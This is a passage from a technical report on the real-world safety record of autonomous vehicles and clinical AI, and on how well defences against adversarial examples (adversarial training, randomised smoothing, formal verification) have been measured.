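Remaining stopped after a collision can also be the wrong response. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo, which braked and stopped on his foot. The car stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. A fixed rule about whether to move after a collision therefore cannot replace knowing where the injured person is.

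Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The omission also matters for the crash statistics, which come from reports the companies write. Waymo's record depends on the same kind of reporting, although a crash with a serious injury usually results in a police report as well.

### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Autopilot and the supervised version of Full Self-Driving are Level 2 systems, so a crash usually involves both a software error and a driver who did not correct it. On March 23, 2018, in Mountain View, California, a Tesla on Autopilot was approaching an exit lane that splits from the highway. According to the NTSB, the software steered the car out of its lane and into the marked area between the two roads. The car accelerated towards a concrete barrier, and neither its collision warning nor its emergency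 braking activated. The driver, who had a game running on his phone, did not react, and he died from his injuries. The lane markings were worn from ordinary use.

NHTSA later reviewed 956 reported crashes for a pattern and in April 2024 published its findings on the 467 it judged relevant. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla had struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. It concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how much control it gave them. This fits the month-long IIHS study in which drivers learned to satisfy the steering wheel sensor without watching the road.

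Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger reminders. Crashes continued, and NHTSA opened a recall query to determine whether the remedy had worked. In October 2024 it opened another investigation, into Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA was investigating whether the software could detect that its cameras no longer gave it enough information. Glare and dust degrade camera images roughly as the simulated blur attack on Transfuser did, but they occur naturally.

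None of these counts is a crash rate. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives data from crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device, which make up about 18% of crashes reported to the police. The agency also lacked mileage data broken down by road and weather. Tesla's robotaxis are also hard to assess because, according to Understanding AI, the company redacts the account of what happened from its federal crash reports.

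### Waymo and stopped school buses

The school bus cases involve repeated failures with no collision, so they do not appear in Waymo's crash rate. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped beside such a bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's investigation, describes how the car then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and along its other side. Waymo said the lights and stop sign "were not visible" from the car's angle (Claims Journal, 2025).

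Waymo later found a different problem, in prediction rather than perception, which it describes in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to NHTSA. Its cars are designed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had recognised a school bus and correctly begun to yield sometimes mispredicted what the bus was about to do. The software then determined that the car was blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

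Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in illegal school bus passings, and updated every affected car between November 5 and 17. The recall of December 10 covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo listed 12 citations and no collisions. The Austin school district listed more incidents, and *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email NHTSA sent to Waymo in November, refers to 19 documented incidents in that city. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports the district's complaint that violations continued after the updates, including one on December 1.

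On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. This is strong evidence that the fix did not end the problem. It does not show that the fix had no effect, because the period after November 17 includes most of a school year, while the period before it includes only about eight weeks of known incidents. Comparing the two periods would require the number of encounters with stopped buses in each. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency is keeping even the total number of incidents confidential. It also quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March.

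Later incidents may also have other causes. In Austin on January 12, 2026, a remote assistant made a mistake that a fix to the car's predictions could not have prevented. The NTSB is still investigating that incident and similar ones in Austin. Public documents on these cases contain no indication that anyone interfered with a car or a bus.

The episode also shows that a crash rate averaged over hundreds of millions of miles can hide a new fault. An update meant to improve prediction introduced one across the whole fleet, yet Waymo's crash rate remained low. If a child had run out at the wrong moment, the car might still have braked in time, since its sensors and collision avoidance were working. On January 23, 2026, near a school in Santa Monica, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before hitting the child, who had minor injuries.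 NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into the crash. Waymo maintains that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time.

### Deliberate interference in traffic

People have interfered with driverless cars on public roads, so far with crude methods. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised Waymo and Cruise cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A crowd burned a Waymo in the city's Chinatown in February 2024, and protesters burned several more in Los Angeles in June 2025. One of the 78 crashes that Understanding AI reviewed also looks deliberate. An SUV cut in front of a Waymo, forced it to stop, and backed into it twice.

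The cone is the closest of these to a physical attack on the driving software. It costs a few dollars and requires no knowledge of the network, and it works because the cars are designed to stop when something is wrong. In their CARLA experiments, Wong and colleagues also found it easier to stop the car than to steer it out of its lane. The activists wanted to immobilise the cars. A stationary car is usually a nuisance on a city street, but the crash on US 101 shows that stopping can be dangerous on a freeway.

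There appears to be no public record of anyone using an adversarial patch, a fake sign or a lidar spoofer to cause a crash in traffic. Investigators explained the crashes described here without such an attack. This is some evidence that people have little motive to attack this way, because those who want to damage a robotaxi have found easier ways. It is weaker evidence that such attacks never happen, since someone could remove a printed sign before anybody inspected the scene. A company that stores its camera images could find the sign later, but only if it thought to look for it.

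### Why a low crash rate does not limit the risk from attackers

Let $c$ be the rate of ordinary crashes per mile, $a$ the number of attacks per mile and $q$ the chance that an attack causes a crash. The observed crash rate is

$$r = c + aq.$$

If almost nobody attacks, $a$ is close to zero and $r$ is close to $c$, whether $q$ is one in a million or nine in ten. Waymo's 271 million miles therefore provide a lot of information about $c$ and almost none about $q$. The RAND calculation has the same limit because it assumes that future miles resemble past ones, and an attacker can make them different.

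Those miles include plenty of graffiti, bent signs and stickers, so a fleet that copes with them has shown resistance to random disturbance. As the tests of noise on image classifiers showed, this is weak evidence that it would resist a deliberate attack. An attacker can search for the rare pattern that causes a failure and put it where the consequences are worst.

Attacks can also repeat in a way that ordinary crashes do not. Suppose 200 robotaxis running the same software pass a junction each day, and someone puts up a sign there that makes 1% of them crash. That would cause two crashes a day. Waymo's entire fleet had about 180 injury crashes up to June 2026, so one sign could cause as many crashes in three months.

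In practice, the company would probably notice after a few crashes and route its cars around the junction. Central control of the fleet is an advantage that owners of ordinary cars lack. Its value depends on how fast the company recognises the cause. Waymo finished updating its cars eight weeks after the first known school bus incident, and that fault was one it could study in its own software.

Only attempted attacks can put a limit on $q$. By the same reasoning as in the RAND calculation, showing that $q$ is under 1% would take about 300 independent attempts, all of them unsuccessful, and the result would hold only for attackers no more skilled than the testers. Wang and colleagues made 90 attempts on commercial cars, which is too few, and none of them tested whether a car would crash.

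## Clinical AI in service: outside validation, trials and incident reports

Clinical AI has no equivalent of Waymo's crash rate. According to *From model failure to system harm*, no one has published an estimate of the harm linked to these systems per patient exposed to them. The evidence comes from tests of models at new hospitals, studies of their use with patients, and records of recalls and injuries.

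### A sepsis model tested from outside

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that can damage organs, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had tested it adequately.

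In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen patient without it:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_{\text{sepsis}} > s_{\text{no sepsis}}).$$

Epic had reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the Michigan team measured 0.63, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Alerts could most help patients whose doctors did not give antibiotics in time, and the model flagged 183 of them, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

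The two results differ partly because the groups defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. This made the model look accurate without telling the doctor anything new. The Michigan team excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

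Epic's model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient and converts the total into a probability. Because it is not a deep network, its failure is no evidence about adversarial examples or image recognition. It does show that a developer's choice of labels can inflate a model's measured accuracy, and that hospitals may not notice before they buy. Both problems can affect deep networks too. Epic's model did worse in some other outside tests than it did at Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

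Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, built from many small decision trees. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, after each system had tuned it on its own past patients (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and it did better at every site.

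The model still produces many false alarms. With the alert set at a score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan, it would flag 25 of the roughly 41 sepsis visits in every 1,000, along with 163 of the 959 visits without sepsis. To catch one case due to begin within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could catch the same 60% with the alert set at 37, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's setting.

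The improved AUC leaves out some patients. The new version is unreliable in the first hour if the hospital has no blood count yet, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis, which would make the model look better than it is. The researchers found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the switch, so this effect was probably small. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model.

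### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

Deep networks can also fail at a new hospital because they have learned to predict disease partly from where an image was taken, a problem that is harder to see. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. Radiologists had reported pneumonia in about 34% of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1% of the NIH images. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86 on the combined collection.

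The network could use the same shortcut. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time, helped by details such as the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the image. The pneumonia network scored 0.93 on new images from the two hospitals in its training data and 0.82 on images from Indiana University.

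The network could have scored lower in Indiana because the images there were harder, so the researchers also resampled the training images to vary the difference in pneumonia rates between the two training hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on images from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one as at the other, its score rose on images from those hospitals but not on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the network had learned to use the hospital as a clue.

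The same problem spread during the pandemic, when many researchers built COVID-19 detectors from public X-ray collections in which the infected patients came from one source and the uninfected from another. A network could get almost every answer right just by recognising the source. In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues showed that such networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals and relied on features such as text printed on the image and the position of the patient's shoulders.

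Unlike nonrobust features, these shortcuts, such as metal markers, are visible to people. Held-out images from the same hospitals contain the same markers, so ordinary test accuracy cannot reveal the problem.

Performance can fall less than this when a model moves to a new site. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. When networks trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one protocol were tested on another's, their AUC fell by 0.05 on average, less than half the drop between New York and Indiana. The two studies concern different diseases and types of scan, so they do not establish a typical drop, and a hospital has to test a model on its own patients to find out how much its performance will fall there.

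### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A model can also read images accurately but fit poorly into a clinic's workflow. Google developed a deep network that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In Thailand, nurses photograph patients' eyes and often wait weeks for a specialist to read the images, whereas the network could produce a result within minutes.

Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied how 11 Thai clinics used a deep learning system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs, and published the results in 2020. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) because their quality was too low. Few clinics had a room that they could darken properly for the photographs. Under the study's original rules, a patient whose image was rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong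 with the eye. The trip could mean losing a day's work. Slow internet connections also delayed screening. At one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100.

Refusing to grade a poor image is safer than guessing, but refusals must count as part of the system's performance. A network that grades 79% of images with high accuracy has not screened the patients whose images it refused. Laboratory tests on good photographs do not reveal this failure, which involved neither an attacker nor a wrong diagnosis.

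In 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported better results from a larger study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The network found 91.4% of the cases that threatened sight, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images, and both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. The study had no comparison group without AI and did not measure whether fewer people went blind. It does show that accurate screening was possible after the difficulties of the first months.

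### The MASAI mammography trial

A randomised trial can show whether patients do better with a network than without it. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The software, Transpara, is a convolutional network. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how Transpara sent scans with low or intermediate risk scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two, and supported the radiologists' decisions.

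*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists in a trial of AI-supported mammography screening found more cancers while their reading workload fell by 44%. The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published that result in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

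| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower, roughly 82 with AI against 93 without, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

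The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, though it needs careful reading. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which for the AI group is

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4+1.55} \approx 80.5\%.$$

The cancer detection rate includes cancers that would never have harmed the patient. AI support added 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening but reduced interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, by about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening. Many were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful, but only later screening rounds and death rates can confirm this.

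MASAI is still the strongest evidence that a deep network can help in a clinic. It also puts the experiments on automation bias in perspective, because any cancers that the Swedish radiologists missed by trusting the software are already included in the trial's totals. In the first 80,033 women, false alarms were equally common in both groups, at 1.5%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*

However, an average over 53,000 women is weak evidence of how the software performs on rare images. Suppose one mammogram in 10,000 has an unusual artefact that makes the software miss any cancer present. About five women in the AI group would have such an image. Since about eight women in 1,000 had cancer, the chance that even one of the five did is about 4%. The fault would therefore almost certainly not have changed the trial's result.

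Neither the trial nor Waymo's crash rate shows how likely an attack is to succeed. The way a clinic uses the software limits what an attack could do. In MASAI, an attacker who lowered a scan's risk score could cause one radiologist to read it instead of two. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* also describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read every scan without seeing the software's result. A high score could only add the scan to a joint review, so a falsely low score would not have reduced the number of radiologists reading it.

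### Recalls

A serious fault in a device on sale should lead to a recall, in which the manufacturer removes the device or corrects it, often with a software update. Four studies have counted recalls of products on the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of AI-enabled devices: *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025); *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025); *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026); and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*.

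| Study | Devices examined | Recalls | Most common cause or problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 182, of 60 devices | Diagnostic or measurement errors (60%) |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | 162 | Software design (42%) |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 | 113, of 40 devices | Software problems (75%) |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 devices | Problems with use (reported for 12 of the 43) |

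The four studies cover many of the same devices, so their results are not independent. The causes they report differ mainly because the researchers classified them differently. If badly designed software gives a wrong measurement, one study can count it as a measurement error and another as a software design problem. Chen and colleagues found that software design accounted for 7% of recalls among comparable devices without AI, so software causes a larger share of recalls in AI products.

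None of these categories separates neural network errors from other faults. The software problems in *Benefit-Risk Reporting* include ordinary programming faults, such as scans that went missing or went to several patients. Other recalls involved weak batteries and faulty locks. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware but only 2.1% of those that are software alone. Many recalls therefore concern machines in which AI is only one component.

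Recalls tend to come early. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days in Ren and colleagues' study, and Lee and colleagues found that 43% of recalls came within a year, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. These figures can exaggerate how early recalls come, because many AI devices are too new to have had a late one. Lee and colleagues' estimates that allow for this still show the yearly risk falling as devices age. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that.

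That pattern would make sense if devices got their first real test in use on patients. Most of these devices reach the market because they resemble an earlier product, a route that does not require a trial on patients (see the section on regulators). In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that missing information about clinical studies was associated with a 39% higher risk of recall, but the uncertainty range included no increase. Lee and colleagues found a clearer link, with odds of recall 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation. Neither study can show that a clinical trial would have prevented the recalls.

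Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest investors may push such companies to launch too fast. Large companies may also sell more units and have more staff looking for faults, so the higher number of recalls could partly reflect better monitoring.

### Reports of malfunctions and injuries

The FDA also collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report these events, while doctors and patients may choose to. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 linked to 823 AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them.

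Details in the reports are often missing or misleading. No report gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. Both reports filed as deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, but neither linked the death to the device. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment, and the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst. Some faulty glucose readings came from expired test strips. A small number of reports does not mean that a device is low-risk. A remote patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the staff.

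A Reuters investigation, republished in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), counted 1,401 reports on AI devices from 2021 to October 2025. Only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The most serious concerned TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. TruDi had eight reports in about three years on sale without AI, and at least 100 in about four years after its maker added machine learning in 2021. At least ten people were injured in the later period. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, denies that TruDi or its AI is linked to the injuries.

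The increase is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that AI made the operations more dangerous. The number of reports $R$ depends on how many times surgeons use the device ($N$), the chance $h$ of a reportable event at each use, and the share $s$ of those events that someone reports:

$$R = N h s.$$

Reports per year rose about ninefold. If surgeons used TruDi three times as often and reported three times as large a share of problems, those changes would explain the whole rise with no change in $h$. MAUDE records neither $N$ nor $s$. Publicity can raise $s$. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a study of a different type of device, lists this distortion among the database's limits. Even a correct report that an injury happened while TruDi was running does not establish whether the surgeon, the hardware or the network was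 at fault.

Under-reporting is probably worse for AI than for a device that visibly breaks. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns an 80% chance of a disease to a patient who turns out not to have it. Nobody can call that a malfunction, because an 80% estimate leaves a 20% chance that the patient doesn't have the disease. If the model gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly wrong, but each doctor sees only a few of those patients and has nothing to report. Doctors may also ignore a useless tool rather than report it. No single incident report could have revealed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model, which the Michigan team found by comparing thousands of scores with outcomes.

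The same limits apply to surgical robots, which have a longer history of reports. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) found 10,624 reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013, including reports of 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. Typical malfunctions of these surgeon-controlled robots included electrical sparks and broken pieces falling into the patient.

### Deliberate attacks

Little has been publicly documented about attacks on clinical models in use, as Finlayson and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both noted. Mirsky and colleagues had permission for their covert test on a hospital's CT scanner.

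Incident reports are unlikely to reveal such attacks. Chen and colleagues list 42 official causes of recalls, from labelling mistakes to storage, and none is tampering. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* found that the naming systems regulators use to classify devices have no codes for AI, so researchers must pick out the relevant reports by hand. An altered scan that hid a tumour from the software would look like any other missed cancer unless somebody had kept the original image to compare. Insurance fraud might injure nobody, leaving no reason to file a report.

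Ordinary cyberattacks on hospitals are much better documented. The WannaCry ransomware forced English hospitals and clinics to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments in 2017, and a 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, delayed a result and contributed to a patient's death.

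## Defences and how well they have been measured

Incident records contain little information about attacks, so evidence that a defence works has to come from tests and proofs. Engineers can make a network harder to fool, or design the rest of the system to limit the damage when the network is wrong. Researchers have measured in detail how well single networks resist attack, but have much less evidence about complete vehicles, robots and clinics.

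### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, engineers train the network on attacked images instead of ordinary ones. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Adversarial training aims to minimise the maximum loss an attacker can cause. For each batch of images, engineers use projected gradient descent (PGD) to find changes that raise the loss, then adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on the changed images. With ten attack steps, each adjustment takes eleven gradient calculations instead of one, so training needs about eleven times as much computation. The method does not guarantee robustness, because another attack may find a change that PGD missed.

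RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks such networks on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker can change each brightness value by up to 8/255. The table shows selected entries as of April 2026.

| Network | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
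| Best entry from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best entry from 2024, and overall | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Progress has slowed since 2020, and the leaderboard listed no network newer than 2024. An attacker can still make the leading network misclassify about 21% of the images it would otherwise get right. Its training used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number of real training images in CIFAR-10. A hospital with a few thousand scans of a rare disease would struggle to do the same. Scores are lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best network on RobustBench gets 75.22% of unaltered images right and 42.66% under attack.

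On CIFAR-10, the leading network's ordinary accuracy is only about one percentage point below that of the standard network in the table. This gap understates the loss in accuracy because the standard network is much smaller. When Bunzel matched architectures on ImageNet, the average loss was 8.5 points.

### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

Many published defences worked only against the attacks that their inventors tried. A common reason is that the defence hides the gradient. Suppose it rounds every brightness value to one of a few levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Changes that fool the network still exist, and an attacker can find them by ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient, or by attacking a similar network and reusing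 the changes that fool it.

In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues bypassed thirteen more defences, although most of the inventors had tried to test theirs against adaptive attacks.

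RobustBench runs the same set of attacks, AutoAttack, on every network. AutoAttack combines white-box attacks with a black-box attack that needs no gradient. The benchmark's paper, *RobustBench*, reports that AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures that the defences' inventors had originally published. Several defences published in 2019 and 2020 score below 2% on the leaderboard.

Even AutoAttack can overestimate a defence's robustness. Some entries add a component to a network that is already on the leaderboard, so we can check what the component contributes. The table gives accuracy under attack for four of these entries.

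| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on the 2024 leader, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on the 2023 leader, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Each component seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack. Testers then attacked the neural ODE with images designed to fool the original network, and attacked MeanSparse using a smooth approximation in place of its new component. Under these attacks, all four networks were slightly less robust than the ones they were meant to improve.

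A credible evaluation assumes that the attacker knows the defence and designs an attack specifically for it. It also includes attacks that do not use gradients, and checks that accuracy falls to zero when the attacker may change the image without limit. If accuracy stays high in that check, the attack is failing and the test does not measure the network's robustness. Publishing the network lets other people attack it too. RobustBench excludes defences that make random choices or run an optimisation loop for each image, because these can defeat particular attacks without making the network more robust.

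### Randomised smoothing

A certificate proves that no change up to a certain size can alter the network's answer, so no future attack within that limit can succeed. Randomised smoothing can provide a certificate for a large network without analysing its parameters. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the image, uses the network to classify the noisy copy, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer.

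Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the answer cannot change if the attacker's change is smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values, so it grows with both the number of values changed and the amount of each change. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.99 and $p_B$ = 0.01,

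$$R = 0.25 \times (2.326 + 2.326) \approx 1.16.$$

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this covers an attacker who changes a single value from black to full brightness. But a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing all of them by 1/255 has size 1.52, which is already outside the guarantee. A sticker that covers 5% of the image and changes each value there by 0.5 has size

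$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.05 \times 150{,}528} \approx 43.$$

For the certificate to cover the sticker with the same probabilities, the noise would need a standard deviation of almost 19 times the full brightness range, which would make the image unrecognisable. This certificate therefore provides no evidence about robustness to stickers on road signs, although other certificates exist for patches.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. To be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.99, the system needs about 690 noisy copies that all get the same answer. A car that processes 30 frames a second would have to run its network over 20,000 times a second. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can still be certified for that wrong answer.

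### Formal verification

Formal verification proves a property by calculating what the network can output for every input in a given range. The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. Consider a network with two inputs and two neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad s = h_2 - h_1.$$

Suppose the network is right as long as the score $s$ is positive. The input is $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.05. Then $x_1$ lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and $x_2$ between 0.15 and 0.25, so $h_1$ lies between 0.3 and 0.5 and $h_2$ between 0.7 and 0.9. The score is at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, which proves that no attack within this limit can succeed.

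With a budget of 0.15, the same calculation puts $h_1$ between 0.1 and 0.7 and $h_2$ between 0.5 and 1.1. The lower bound on the score is −0.2, so the proof fails even though the network is safe. The true score $s$ equals $2x_2$, which is at least 0.1 throughout this range. The interval bound is too low because it combines the lowest $h_2$ with the highest $h_1$, which would require $x_1$ to be small and large at once. Splitting the range of $x_1$ into four equal parts and checking each separately raises the lower bound to 0.025 and completes the proof. The strongest tools use tighter bounds and split the problem in a similar way, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

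*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest for these tools, which had 13 tools and 3,618 problems that year. α,β-CROWN won, as it had the previous year. Second place went to Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code.

The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe what the tools must prove about these networks.

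| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | Ten rules about which turn to advise |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives changes of 1/255 per value |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives changes of 1 to 15 brightness steps |
| VGG-16, classifies everyday photographs | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one pixel and all pixels |

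The largest figure is easy to misread because VGG-16 accounted for only 18 of the 3,618 problems, and a proof about one changed pixel is much weaker than a proof about the whole image. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Another problem set covers a camera that moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 problems in the main track, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample, so the tools can find faults as well as rule them out.

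The tools and the computers they run on also introduce errors. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one type of hardware but not on another, because each type rounded numbers differently. A proof based on exact arithmetic may therefore not quite apply to the chip in a car.

Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this can make it less accurate. One such network from 2020, listed on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, has a proven accuracy of 32.24% within the budget of 8/255. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy only to 32.64%, so the proven figure is close to the highest that could be proved. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

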